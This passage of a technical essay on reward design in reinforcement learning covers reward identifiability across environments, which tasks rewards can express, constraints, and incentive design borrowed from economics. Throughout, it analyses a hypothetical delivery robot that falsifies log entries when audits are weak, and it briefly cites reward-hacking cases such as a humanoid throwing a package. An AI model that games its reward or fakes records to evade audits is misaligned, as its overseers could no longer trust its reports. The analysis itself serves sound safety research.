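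The original proof wrongly assumes that all the possible next states must share the same potential. Random transitions require only that the *expected* potential be the same for every action. The formula from Cao and colleagues leads to a correct condition for a noisy demonstrator with known λ. A state-only reward is fixed up to a constant if the differences between the actions' rows of next-state probabilities within each state, pooled across all states, have rank n − 1. This means the demonstrator's choices must affect where it goes in enough different ways to show how it ranks every state.

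Other researchers reported poor transfer when they used the adversarial method as a baseline. Zhang and colleagues blame this on a popular training algorithm, soft actor-critic, which adds a bonus for random behaviour. They argue that this bonus makes the learned reward depend on the old dynamics. In their five transfer tests, they got the best results by learning the reward with a different algorithm and using soft actor-critic only to train the new agents, which performed almost as well as agents trained on the true reward.

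### Watching the same demonstrator in two environments

A second environment can remove the ambiguity without restricting the form of the reward. Suppose the program also watches the courier on the ice and finds that the bridge is now worth 0.11 less than the road, or 0.70. It then has two equations:

0.95x + 0.05y = 0.90
0.85x + 0.15y = 0.70

The only solution is x = 1 and y = −1. A bridge with three possible outcomes would need three sets of probabilities, since each environment gives one equation per action.

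For rewards stored by state and action, two environments can be enough however many states there are. Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different kernels, or in some cases two different discount factors, fix the reward up to a constant. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the requirement on the kernels as a rank condition from Rolland and colleagues (2022):

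rank [E − γP₀, E − γP₁] = 2n − 1

Each matrix has a row for every state-action pair and a column for every state. P₀ and P₁ hold the transition probabilities, and E has a 1 where the row's state matches the column. The columns of E − γP₀ span all the reward changes that cannot be detected from behaviour under P₀, and the columns of E − γP₁ do the same for P₁. A rank of 2n − 1 means that only constant shifts are undetectable under both. Exact transfer to every kernel requires this rank, even if the kernels are restricted to a small neighbourhood.

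The condition is either true or false, but real data contain errors, so it also matters how different the environments are. Suppose the program's estimates of the bridge's value can be off by up to 0.01 in either direction. With observations at p = 0.05 and p = 0.15, the estimated difference between a fall and a safe crossing lies between −2.2 and −1.8, close to the true −2. With observations at p = 0.05 and p = 0.06, it could be anywhere from −4 to 0, and a difference of 0 would give a fall the same estimated value as a safe crossing.

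Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the rank condition does not prevent this. Their example pairs the two-state environment where actions have no effect with one where a single action in state 0 raises the chance of staying there by β. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. The rank condition holds for any β above zero, but if β is tiny, the demonstrator still acts almost at random and the opposite reward fits almost as well. With β at 0.01, γ at 0.9 and λ at 1, the demonstrator picks the better action in state 0 about 50.2% of the time. It would take roughly 190,000 observed choices to distinguish this from the 49.8% expected under the opposite reward with 97.5% reliability.

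They replace the yes-or-no test with principal angles, which measure how much the two sets of unnoticed reward changes differ in direction once constants are removed. If the smallest angle is large, a reward that approximately explains both demonstrators is approximately right under any kernel. With one demonstrator, they can guarantee transfer only to kernels close to the original.

### Choosing which dynamics to observe

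Demonstrations are hard to obtain, so it helps to know which dynamics to collect them under. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learning program choose these dynamics from a fixed set. For instance, a robotics laboratory might be able to change an object's friction easily but need a skilled operator for each demonstration.

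Their method first cycles through the available kernels to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then calculates how sensitive the demonstrator's choices under each kernel would be to small changes in the reward. It requests the next demonstration under the kernel that would reveal the most about the aspects of the reward that earlier demonstrations left uncertain. They prove that, after the first phase, the worst shortfall across the set of kernels shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on the size of the set. For kernels outside the set, any aspect of the reward that no available kernel reveals adds an error that more demonstrations can't reduce.

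In one experiment, each problem had 20 states, five actions and ten available kernels. These kernels either all differed from one another by about the same amount or differed unevenly, with some nearly redundant. After 100 demonstrations, the researchers tested each method on 1,000 new kernels and recorded its worst shortfall against the optimal policy.

| Method | Evenly different kernels | Unevenly different kernels |
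|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Cycling first, then active choice | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| Earlier method for choosing environments | 0.033 | 0.165 |
| Cycling throughout | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| Reward learned under one kernel | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Policy copied under one kernel | 0.151 | 0.200 |

Learning a reward under one kernel did worse than copying the policy, so the supposed advantage of learning a reward appeared only when the dynamics varied. When the kernels differed from one another by similar amounts, cycling through them gave almost all of the benefit. Actively choosing kernels mattered when many of them were redundant.

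Active choice from the start also helped in a set of 100 random mazes, matching with 20 demonstrations what cycling achieved with 100. The program often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. A demonstrator who can't reach any goal wanders evenly, which shows that the other squares all have the same reward. The proofs cover only the version with an initial cycling phase, though active choice from the start did at least as well in these tests. All the environments were small enough to solve exactly, and the simulated demonstrators followed the assumed model of choice.

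Dynamics and goals can also change together. *ConTraIRL* (2026) learns a separate representation of each and tests them in new combinations on four simulated bodies. Its agents achieved 93% to 97% of the expert's return, compared with 50% to 57% for an earlier method, TraIRL. The two methods did about equally well when only the dynamics changed, so the gain came from handling new combinations.

### Learning the reward and the new policy together

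Most methods learn a reward first and then optimise it in the new environment. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) compares this two-stage approach with a coupled one, which solves the Bellman equations of both environments as a single system. In the two-stage approach, any error left over from fitting the old environment passes directly into the new reward. Solving the equations together cancels the direct effect of that error, but errors in the estimated dynamics remain.

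The test used a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight possible treatments. The new environment had different dynamics, a different discount factor and a different level of randomness in the policy. The program had 2,500 episodes of expert treatment from the old environment and 25,000 episodes of ordinary data from the new one. In the least random setting, the coupled method cut the mean squared error in state values from 83.4 to 6.7. Regret fell only from 0.171 to 0.168, because most of the errors the method removed hadn't changed which treatment came out best. The method is therefore more useful for predicting how patients will fare than for choosing a treatment policy, where it gains little.

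More than one reward fits, and the method selects one only by assuming that the reward for a reference action is known. In the simulator, that action was giving no treatment. If that assumption is wrong, the program will transfer the wrong reward, however accurately it estimates everything else.

### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

All these results assume that the learning program has a correct model of how the demonstrator turns rewards into choices. As Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, people are rarely perfectly optimal, or noisy in exactly the assumed way.

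Suppose the courier wants the same things as the designer but thinks the bridge is twice as dangerous as it is. The courier then values crossing at 1 − 4p instead of 1 − 2p, and so takes the road at p = 0.05. A program that assumes the courier's beliefs are accurate will infer that a fall has a reward of −3, since (1 − p) − 3p is also 1 − 4p. This explanation fits at every value of p, so watching the courier on more bridges cannot reveal the mistake. Now suppose p is 0.10 and roadworks lengthen the road to five steps, which lowers its value to 0.66. Using the inferred reward, the robot values the bridge at 0.60 and takes the road, although the bridge is really worth 0.80.

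More data won't help. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the squared error in the estimated reward shrinks in proportion to 1/n with n demonstrations, even if the model of the demonstrator is wrong. But they measure that error from the best-fitting reward, so for this courier the estimated penalty converges to 3. Villin and colleagues show that a wrong model adds an error to their transfer guarantee, proportional to how far the demonstrator falls short of optimal under the assumed model. The added error is therefore small when the demonstrator is nearly optimal under that model.

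Varied dynamics do expose some mistakes. A courier who hasn't noticed the ice might cross at p = 0.15, which implies a penalty of at most 0.27. If the same courier refuses a bridge with a warning sign and p = 0.12, the penalty must be at least 0.58. No reward fits both choices, so the assumption about the courier must be wrong. For errors that stay consistent, the designer needs other evidence, such as couriers' estimates of how often people fall or their comparisons of outcomes that have already happened.

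### Testing a learned reward before using it

The designer should start by collecting demonstrations in environments whose dynamics differ in the ways likely to change, and differ enough to affect the demonstrator's choices. If p may rise, the data should include an icy bridge. If simulations are easy to run but demonstrations are hard to collect, the method from Villin and colleagues can choose the environments, and one version chooses them all in advance. The designer should set some environments aside for testing.

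The next step is to fit several rewards that explain the data about equally well and optimise each under the held-out dynamics. If they all lead to the same policy, the remaining ambiguity doesn't matter under those dynamics. Otherwise, the differences between the policies show the designer which further demonstration or comparison would help. In the bridge example, the three rewards in the first table do not all lead to the same policy at p = 0.15.

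Learned rewards can agree with each other and still be wrong, because they may all have been inferred using the same wrong model of the demonstrator. As with a hand-written reward, the designer therefore has to optimise policies under the new dynamics, with an optimiser strong enough to expose any flaws, and then score them on the true reward or have people judge the outcomes.

Optimising a policy for every candidate reward can be slow, so researchers have developed ways to measure the distance between two rewards directly. These methods require a reference reward, such as the known reward in a test simulator. Gleave and colleagues introduced EPIC in 2020, Wulfe and colleagues DARD in 2022, and Skalse and colleagues STARC in 2023.

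| Measure | Uses the dynamics? | Differences it ignores | What a small distance guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | No | Scale and potential-based shaping | Limited regret under any kernel, if the comparison covers the transitions that the policies make |
| DARD | Yes, through an estimated model | Scale and potential-based shaping | No proven limit on regret |
| STARC | Yes | Scale, potential-based shaping, and redistribution under the chosen kernel | Limited worst-case regret under the chosen kernel |

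EPIC converts two rewards to a standard form that removes any shaping, then measures their correlation over a sample of transitions. Because it doesn't use the kernel, it distinguishes a reward function that rewards falls from the true one even at p = 0.05. But the sample may include impossible transitions, where a learned reward can take any value. DARD uses a model of the dynamics to concentrate on realistic transitions, and in simulated physical tasks it predicted the performance of the resulting policies better than EPIC.

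STARC gives the tightest guarantee, since a large distance also proves that some policies would have high regret. But the guarantee holds only for the kernel used to calculate the distance. If the robot can choose only between the two routes, the true reward and the one that rewards falls have a STARC distance of zero at p = 0.05. At p = 0.15 their distance is the maximum possible, because they rank the routes in opposite orders. A designer who uses STARC to check a reward for transfer should therefore calculate the distance under the new dynamics, or under several plausible versions of them.

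## Deciding whether any reward can produce the desired behaviour

A designer whose reward keeps failing can ask whether any reward would work. If the designer sees every state and action, and the agent optimises exactly the reward it gets, the answer depends on whether the designer wants particular actions, particular outcomes or a pattern across the whole policy. Fewer behaviours are possible when actions are hidden or the budget is limited.

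### Paying for the right action

If the designer wants one particular action in each state, a suitable reward always exists. It gives the agent 1 for taking the action that the chosen policy prescribes and 0 for any other. An agent that always follows the policy receives 1 at every step, for a discounted return of 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9. This is the highest possible return, because no step gives more than 1. An agent that departs from the policy receives 0 at that step and can't make up the loss later, so its return from that step is at most 9. This argument doesn't depend on the kernel, so the chosen policy is the only optimal one under any dynamics.

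The argument assumes that the process never ends. Suppose the designer wants the delivery robot to take the bridge, but to keep going if it is ever on the road. Crossing the bridge earns 1 and ends the task. Setting out on the road earns 0, but the next two steps are worth 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, so the robot takes the road to keep collecting reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, avoid this problem by giving 0 for every permitted action and −1 for any other. The bridge is then worth 0 and the road −1, so the robot takes the bridge.

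This version also lets the designer permit several actions in a state. Skalse and Abate prove that a set of policies is the full set of optimal policies for some reward exactly when it consists of all the policies that choose only from a list of permitted actions in each state. A reward can therefore never make a random policy the only optimal one. For example, any reward that makes it optimal to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability also makes it optimal to play rock every time.

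To write a reward function that rewards specific actions, the designer must already know the right action in every state, including states the agent rarely visits. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) object in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that defining a goal as a policy leaves the agent little to work out for itself.

The behaviour also stays the same when a change in dynamics alters its outcome. A robot penalised for leaving the bridge route falls once in 20 crossings when p is 0.05 and once in two when p is 0.5, so the true value of its behaviour drops from 0.90 to 0. But it wouldn't start making false log entries if it became able to, as long as the designer's penalty covers every action not on the list. Rewarding specific actions therefore suits rules that should hold whatever the consequences, such as never falsifying the log, better than jobs where the right action depends on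 conditions.

### Rewards on states alone

Rewards that depend only on the state can produce fewer behaviours than rewards that can also depend on the action. Suppose a robot stands at a fork where the left turn leads to X and the right turn to Y, and the task ends at either place. The left turn is strictly best only if X has the higher reward. If the destinations are swapped, the left turn is strictly best only if Y has the higher reward, so no single state reward makes it strictly best in both environments. A reward on actions can do this by giving the left turn a higher reward than the right.

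The conflict arises because the right turn also leads to a different place in each environment. If it led to a third place, Z, in both, the designer could make the left turn best in both by giving X and Y higher rewards than Z.

A designer who cares about the destination may prefer the weaker reward. If the robot is supposed to reach X, then after the swap it should turn right, and a reward for being at X makes it do so.

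### Outcomes that no policy reaches

A reward can only produce behaviour that the dynamics allow. Suppose the designer wants at least 90% of parcels to arrive on the first step and at most 2% of trips to end in the river. With p at 0.05, a robot that takes the bridge on a fraction q of its trips delivers 0.95q of the parcels on the first step and falls on 0.05q of the trips. To meet the first requirement, q must be at least 0.947, and to meet the second, it must be at most 0.4. No policy meets both, so no reward can produce this result.

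In a larger problem, the designer can test for this without searching through policies. Let ρ(s, a) be the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. A table of such numbers describes a possible policy exactly when none of them is negative and every state s′ satisfies

Σ ρ(s′, a) over a = start(s′) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · ρ(s, a) over s and a

where start(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. In words, every visit to a state comes either from starting there or from arriving there. These conditions are linear, so linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can check whether any policy meets a set of linear demands on the visits. If none does, the designer must relax the demands or change what the agent can reach.

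### Tasks that no reward expresses

Some behaviours are possible but still have no suitable reward. Abel and colleagues consider three ways to specify a task:

- **A set of acceptable policies.** Every acceptable policy must be optimal from the starting state, and every other policy must be worse. In a looser version, acceptable policies can differ in value as long as each one beats every unacceptable policy.
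- **An ordering of policies.** The values of the policies must follow the designer's ranking, which may leave some policies unranked.
- **An ordering of trajectories.** The discounted rewards from histories of a fixed length must follow the designer's ranking of those histories.

They prove that, for each kind of specification, some tasks in some environments have no suitable reward. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) restate the result for acceptable sets as if every finite environment had such a task. That is too strong, because in an environment with one state the designer can always reward the acceptable actions.

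The standard counterexample is an either-or task. A robot alternates between two sites, East and West, starting at East, and uses radio channel 1 or 2 at each. To avoid interference, it should use different channels at the two sites, but either assignment is fine. With γ = 0.9, the discounted number of visits is 5.26 for East and 4.74 for West. Let x be the extra reward for using channel 2 instead of channel 1 at East, and y the extra reward at West. The table gives the value of each policy compared with using channel 1 everywhere.

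| Channels (East, West) | Acceptable? | Value | x = 0.9, y = 1 | x = 0.9, y = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2 | Yes | 4.74y | 4.74 | −4.74 |
| 2, 1 | Yes | 5.26x | 4.74 | 4.74 |
| 2, 2 | No | 5.26x + 4.74y | 9.47 | 0 |

The values of the two acceptable policies have the same sum as those of the two unacceptable ones, whatever x and y are. The acceptable policies therefore can't both have higher values than both unacceptable ones, so even the looser version of the task is impossible. Abel and colleagues prove that no change to the dynamics or the discount factor makes the either-or task expressible.

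"Always move in the same direction" fails on a grid for a similar reason. If always moving left and always moving up are both optimal from every square, then both moves are optimal in every square, so a robot that zigzags between left and up is also optimal.

Tasks that no reward can express are common. In an environment with four states and three actions, where every policy visits every state, there are 3,240 possible pairs of deterministic policies. By Skalse and Abate's rule, a reward can make the two policies in a pair the only optimal deterministic ones for just 324 of these pairs, those that differ in exactly one state. Abel and colleagues tested randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small environments and found some inexpressible tasks in nearly every setting. The share of expressible tasks fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

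### A program that finds the reward

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies, it works as follows.

1. List the "fringe", which contains every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in exactly one state.
2. Calculate the discounted visits ρ for each acceptable policy and each fringe policy. A policy's value is r · ρ, the sum of each reward multiplied by its visits.
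3. Use linear programming to find rewards that give all acceptable policies the same value and put every fringe policy at least ε below them, with ε as large as possible. (The rewards need limits, such as −1 and 1, or ε could grow without end.)
4. If ε is above zero, return the rewards. Otherwise, report that none exists.

Comparing against the fringe is enough because an agent can turn any suboptimal policy into an optimal one by improving it one state at a time. If it starts from an unacceptable policy, it must pass through a fringe policy before it reaches an acceptable one. The unacceptable policy is therefore no better than that fringe policy, which is worse than every acceptable policy. With 50 states, two actions in each and one acceptable policy, the program needs only 50 comparisons.

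In the radio task, the fringe consists of the two unacceptable policies. Their combined visits equal those of the two acceptable policies, so the constraints add up to 2ε ≤ 0 and the program reports that no reward exists.

Abel and colleagues tried the method on a small grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent slipped sideways on 35% of its moves. The two acceptable policies were very cautious near the fire. A standard learning algorithm soon learnt one of them from the reward produced by the program. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learnt slightly different behaviour.

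The program's running time is polynomial in the size of the environment and the list of acceptable policies, but that list can be enormous. The designer must also know the kernel. If rewards can take only a few fixed values, such as 0 and 1, finding a reward function that produces a given ordering of policies is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm is fast in every case.

### One reward for several environments

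A designer who expects the dynamics to change needs a reward that works under several kernels. If the environments have the same states and actions, the program can combine all their constraints and will find a common reward whenever one exists. But Abel and colleagues prove that a task can be realisable in each environment separately even when no single reward realises it in all of them.

In their example, the agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and should choose *a* in state 1 and *b* in state 2. In the first environment, *a* keeps the agent where it is and *b* moves it to the other state, so the desired policy always ends up in state 1. In the second environment, the two actions swap effects, so the same policy always ends up in state 2. A state reward must therefore favour state 1 in the first environment and state 2 in the second.

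This proof covers only rewards on states. A penalty of 1 for each wrong action would solve the example in both environments. Abel and colleagues only suspect that their result extends to rewards on actions or transitions.

When rewards are assigned to state-action pairs, there may be no single reward that produces a desired ordering of policies in two environments, even if each environment has a suitable reward of its own. Suppose a robot passes two checkpoints in random order and can make a mistake at either without affecting where it goes next. The designer ranks a policy with no mistakes first, policies that always make a mistake at just one checkpoint equal second, and a policy that always makes mistakes at both last. If the robot passes the checkpoints equally often, the two penalties must be equal. If it passes the first twice as often as the second, the penalty at the first must be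 half as large. Only penalties of zero meet both conditions, and they would make all the policies rank equally. The conflict arises because the designer ranks whole policies, while the agent's total penalty depends on how often the transition kernel takes it to each checkpoint.

Skalse and Abate identify another kind of task that depends on the kernel, which they call modal because it concerns what the agent *could* do. An example is "you should always be able to return to the start". In a single known environment, the designer can penalise every state from which return is impossible. But if a flood closes a road, the set of such states changes and the old penalties are wrong. Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward expresses a modal task in all environments, unless the task doesn't really depend on the dynamics. They suggest that the agent could also learn to estimate how easily it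 can return from each state, and that its reward could depend on this estimate. They outline such an algorithm but don't test it.

### Rewards that remember

The radio task becomes easy if the reward can depend on the past. Suppose the robot earns 1 whenever it uses a different channel from the one it used at the previous site. Both acceptable policies then earn 1 at every step after the first, for a return of 9, while the unacceptable ones earn nothing. The robot has to remember its last channel, so each site becomes two states, one for each remembered channel. In this larger problem, the reward depends only on the current state and action.

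The same method works for any score that depends on a whole history. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) shows that such a score splits into rewards for single steps once the state records everything so far. The reward for each step is the change it makes to the score, and without discounting these rewards add up to the total score. Bowling and colleagues use a similar construction, but warn that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute the reward. Twenty choices between two actions produce about a million histories, so an agent that treats each one as a separate state will rarely see the same state twice.

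An aversion to risk can also require memory. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between a further 0 and 1. Suppose the designer scores each policy by its average total reward minus three times the variance of that total. Always choosing 1 scores 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, with no variance, so it scores 1. The best choice therefore depends on the first reward, so the state must record it.

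A reward machine records only the parts of the agent's history that affect the reward. It has a small set of internal states and rules for moving between them when certain events happen. The current internal state determines which reward function applies. For "always move in the same direction", the machine needs to record only which of the four directions the agent moved in first, or that it hasn't moved yet. This multiplies the number of states by five, however long the task lasts. The designer has to work out which events matter, and a program must detect them reliably.

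Making a reward machine more flexible can make it unnecessary. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) criticises an earlier design by Zhou and Li in which both the rules and the rewards can depend on the entire history. Such rewards could express the task without the machine, and they are complicated to calculate.

In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 ways of specifying an objective by which orderings of policies each can express. The 17 include reward machines, long-run average rewards and linear temporal logic, which states conditions such as "eventually deliver the parcel and never fall". Each of these three can express a task that the other two can't. Subramani and colleagues conclude that no method is both highly expressive and easy to optimise with current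 techniques.

### Constraints

The designer can also limit some outcomes directly. Suppose the designer wants as many first-step deliveries as possible, with falls on at most 2% of trips. When p is 0.05, the best policy takes the bridge on 40% of trips. No ordinary reward makes this mixture the only optimal policy. A fall penalty of 2.8 makes the bridge and the road equally good, so the mixture is optimal, but so is taking the bridge every time and falling on 5% of trips.

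The behaviour a constraint allows also changes with the dynamics. If p rises to 0.10, the same limit allows the bridge on only 20% of trips, and if p falls to 0.02, it allows the bridge every time. A reward for specific actions would keep the behaviour fixed and let the number of falls change. But a constraint can become impossible to meet. If falls also occurred on 3% of road trips and p was 0.05, no policy would satisfy the 2% limit, and the designer would need a rule for what to do instead.

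In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) solves the either-or task with two constraints. In the radio version, the discounted number of uses of channel 2 must be at least 2 and at most 8. The acceptable policies have counts of 4.74 and 5.26, while the unacceptable ones have counts of 0 and 10. Miura proves that constraints can separate any acceptable set of deterministic policies from the unacceptable ones, unless an acceptable policy and an unacceptable one have exactly the same discounted visits. This never requires more constraints than there are unacceptable policies, but that can still be far too many to write down.

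This result covers only the policies on the designer's lists. A robot that picks a channel at random on every visit has an expected count of 5, so it satisfies both constraints, but half the time it repeats the channel it used at the previous site. The designer would have to exclude random policies separately or use the reward with memory.

### Which goals have a reward

Bowling and colleagues reply to the counterexamples by defining a goal as a set of preferences between histories, and between gambles over histories, instead of as a list of good policies. The environment then determines which histories are possible. They prove that a reward on single steps can represent these preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms.

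Four of the five axioms are the standard ones of expected utility theory, published by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. The preferences must cover every pair of options and contain no cycles. If A is preferred to B, mixing both with the same chance of C must not change that preference. If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C must be as good as B. The fifth axiom requires that adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a number from 0 to 1, which serves as the discount factor for that step.

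The radio task breaks the fifth axiom. After channel 1 at East, the designer prefers channel 2 at West, but the preference reverses after channel 2 at East. Multiplying by a number from 0 to 1 can weaken or remove a preference, but can't reverse it. A limit on falls breaks the axiom about mixing, because whether another bridge trip is acceptable depends on how many trips already use the bridge.

Abel and colleagues give a second counterexample in which the designer accepts one policy and rejects another that differs only in a state neither ever reaches. Bowling and colleagues don't count this as a genuine goal, since both policies produce the same histories. Their objection is reasonable if the dynamics will never change. If they might, the designer has good reason to care what the agent would do in a state it doesn't currently reach, and can express that concern by requiring the policy to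 be optimal from every state.

Preferences over histories don't mention the environment, so a reward that represents them remains correct when the dynamics change, provided the observations and actions stay the same. A designer whose task has no common reward should therefore try to restate it as a preference about what happens. "Take the bridge when p is below 0.095" requires a different policy for each kernel, but the original reward for deliveries and falls produces that behaviour automatically. Some tasks, including modal ones, can't easily be restated this way, because a history doesn't record what the agent could have done.

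Researchers still disagree about whether reward is the right starting point. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) argues for replacing reward functions with goals, constraints and a model of the world, partly because maximising reward makes plans hard to interpret. Abel and Ho treat reward as one of many languages for expressing goals. Reward programs, for instance, can express more than ordinary rewards, but ordinary rewards allow efficient planning one step at a time.

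In practice, a reward often fails even though a better one exists. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated humanoid that was supposed to push a package gently to a target. Under a reward from Eureka, an automated system that refines rewards using numerical feedback, the humanoid threw the package. Lee and colleagues' system, which also had a model watch videos of the behaviour, found a reward that produced the gentle push. Both systems search by trial and error in a given simulator, so a failed search doesn't prove that no suitable reward exists. The linear program can prove this, but only for problems small enough to write out in full.

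## Designing rewards when actions are hidden or the agent has its own interests

A designer can reward any action they can see, but if they see only the delivery robot's log, they can't tell a false entry from a real delivery. Employers similarly rarely see everything their employees do. Employees also have their own interests, such as avoiding effort, and employers have limited money to spend on incentives. Economists have studied these problems for decades, and some of their results apply directly to reward design.

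### Mechanism design and incentive compatibility

Mechanism design is the study of how to choose rules so that people who pursue their own interests bring about a result the designer wants. A standard example is an auction with secret bids, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth 100 to one bidder. Bidding less than 100 can lose them the painting, and it doesn't lower the price if they win. Bidding more than 100 changes the result only if someone else has bid more than 100, in which case the bidder wins but pays more than the painting is worth to them. The best bid is therefore 100, whatever the others do.

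A mechanism is incentive compatible if each participant does best by behaving as the designer intends. In the auction, this means bidding one's true value. In a job, it means choosing the action the employer wants. The parts of an employment contract correspond to parts of reward design:

| Employment contract | Reward design |
|---|---|
| Employer | Designer |
| Payment scheme | Reward function |
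| Results the employer can verify | Signals from which a program calculates the reward |
| Employee's cost of effort | Rewards the agent already has, if any |
| Incentive compatibility | The intended policy is optimal |

Economists call it adverse selection when an agent has private information, and moral hazard when its actions are hidden. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* that reward design typically involves neither. But the robot's access to the log introduces moral hazard.

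*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) distinguishes exact correspondences, which preserve a problem's solutions, from analogies, which need extra assumptions. The correspondence in the table is exact for an agent that perfectly optimises its total reward, but only an analogy for a trained agent.

An employee has preferences before the contract exists, while a robot may have none until the designer writes a reward. An employer has to compensate an employee for effort, but a robot's designer can usually double every reward without spending anything. Language models are a partial exception, because earlier training may have left them with tendencies that work like prior preferences.

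Mechanism design also usually assumes that participants find their best option, but a trained agent may not. For example, the CoinRun agent ran past its coin, and the small networks in the traffic experiment never found the loophole in their reward. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, therefore call an agent "incentivized" towards a behaviour only if the training signal makes that behaviour more likely, whether or not the agent reasons about rewards.

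### Which actions payments can induce

In Holmstrom's (1979) classic model of employment, an employer who observes only the outcome can base pay only on the outcome. An action is implementable if some such pay scheme makes the agent willing to choose it. The general condition, given in *Moral Hazard and Verifiability* (Hermalin and Katz, 1991), is that an action is implementable unless some mix of other actions produces the same distribution of observed results with lower average disutility for the agent.

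Suppose a courier can pack a parcel in three ways, and the employer sees only whether it arrives intact.

| Packing | Cost in effort | Chance of arriving intact |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | 0 | 0.5 |
| Normal | 4 | 0.7 |
| Careful | 6 | 0.9 |

The employer wants normal packing, because careful packing uses too much material. Let w be the extra pay for an intact parcel. Normal packing beats careless packing only if 0.2w is at least 4, so w must be at least 20. It beats careful packing only if 0.2w is at most 2, so w must be at most 10, and no payment meets both conditions.

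If the courier tosses a coin between careless and careful packing, 70% of parcels arrive intact, just as with normal packing, but the average effort is only 3. Any payment scheme pays the same on average for both, so the courier prefers the coin toss, and at least one of the two actions in it must be better for the courier than normal packing. Conversely, by the theory of linear programming, if no mix of other actions gives the same outcome probabilities with less average effort, some set of payments makes the action optimal for the courier, provided that the payments can be as large as necessary.

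Implementability depends on the dynamics, because they determine how actions lead to observed results. Suppose better padding raises the chance that a normally packed parcel arrives intact to 0.8. To match that chance without packing normally, the courier would have to pack carefully three times out of four and carelessly the rest, which costs 4.5 on average. Normal packing is now implementable with any w between 13.3 and 20, although the efforts and the employer's information haven't changed. If the chance instead fell from 0.8 to 0.7, a payment scheme that had worked would fail, and no change to the payments would fix it.

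Implementable actions can still be expensive. If the employer can't fine the courier for broken parcels, it must pay at least 0.8 × 13.3, or about 10.7 per parcel, to get normal packing, an effort the courier values at 4. Evidence that can't enter the contract may reduce such costs. Hermalin and Katz show that renegotiation can improve welfare when the employer sees some sign of what the agent did but can't prove it. For example, before the parcel arrives, an employer who has watched the packing could offer to replace a risky bonus with a fixed sum.

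### How large a fine must be

Suppose audits catch a false log entry with probability q, and the robot then receives a penalty of c but keeps its reward of 1. A false entry is worth 1 − qc. Honest work is worth 1 − 2p by the bridge or 0.81 by the road, so the robot stays honest only if qc is greater than the smaller of 2p and 0.19.

| Conditions | Best honest route | Its value | qc must exceed | Fine needed if q = 0.05 |
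|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.05 | Bridge | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.0 |
| p = 0.08 | Bridge | 0.84 | 0.16 | 3.2 |
| p = 0.15 | Road | 0.81 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| p = 0.15, road closed | Bridge | 0.70 | 0.30 | 6.0 |

With q at 0.05, a fine of 3 makes qc 0.15. This keeps the robot honest on a dry bridge, but once p passes 0.075 the fine fails and the true value of the robot's behaviour drops from 0.85 to 0. The ice makes honest work less rewarding without affecting false entries or the audits, so the same fine is no longer enough. A designer should therefore set the fine for the worst conditions in which the robot will work. A fine of 4 would be enough at any p while the road is open, but not if the road is closed and p is 0.15.

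The audits are also part of the dynamics. If q drops to 0.03, a fine of 3 gives a qc of only 0.09, and the robot makes false entries even on a dry bridge. Delay also weakens a fine. With γ at 0.9, a fine that comes ten steps after the false entry is discounted to 35% of its size, so the icy bridge would require a fine of 10.9 instead of 3.8.

If q is zero, no fine works, because the robot never pays it. Changing the other payments doesn't help either, because the robot could wait until the third step and then make a false entry, which leaves the same record as a delivery by road and so earns the same payment. If driving costs the robot anything, no payment based on the record can make it prefer the road.

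Crossing the bridge leaves a different record, because 5% of trips end in the water when p is 0.05. A reward of more than 1 for falling would make the bridge better for the robot than a false entry, but driving straight into the river would then be better still. A robot that makes false entries 95% of the time and drives into the river the other 5% leaves the same record as one that always crosses the bridge, but drives much less.

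Even a very large fine may not work, because audits make mistakes. If they wrongly flag a fraction f of real deliveries, an honest trip over the bridge at p = 0.05 is worth 0.90 − 0.95fc, and the fine c works only if c(q − 0.95f) is greater than 0.10. With q at 0.05, the necessary fine rises from 2.0 when f is 0 to about 3.2 when f is 0.02. If f is above about 0.053, no fine works, because raising it hurts honest robots more than dishonest ones.

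### When the checker also responds to incentives

So far the chance of detection has been fixed, but whoever carries out the audits may also respond to incentives. Agarwal and colleagues study this problem with two AI agents. A solver answers questions, and an auditor decides which answers to check. They start from Gary Becker's 1968 analysis of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance and severity of punishment. The solver's incentive to behave is

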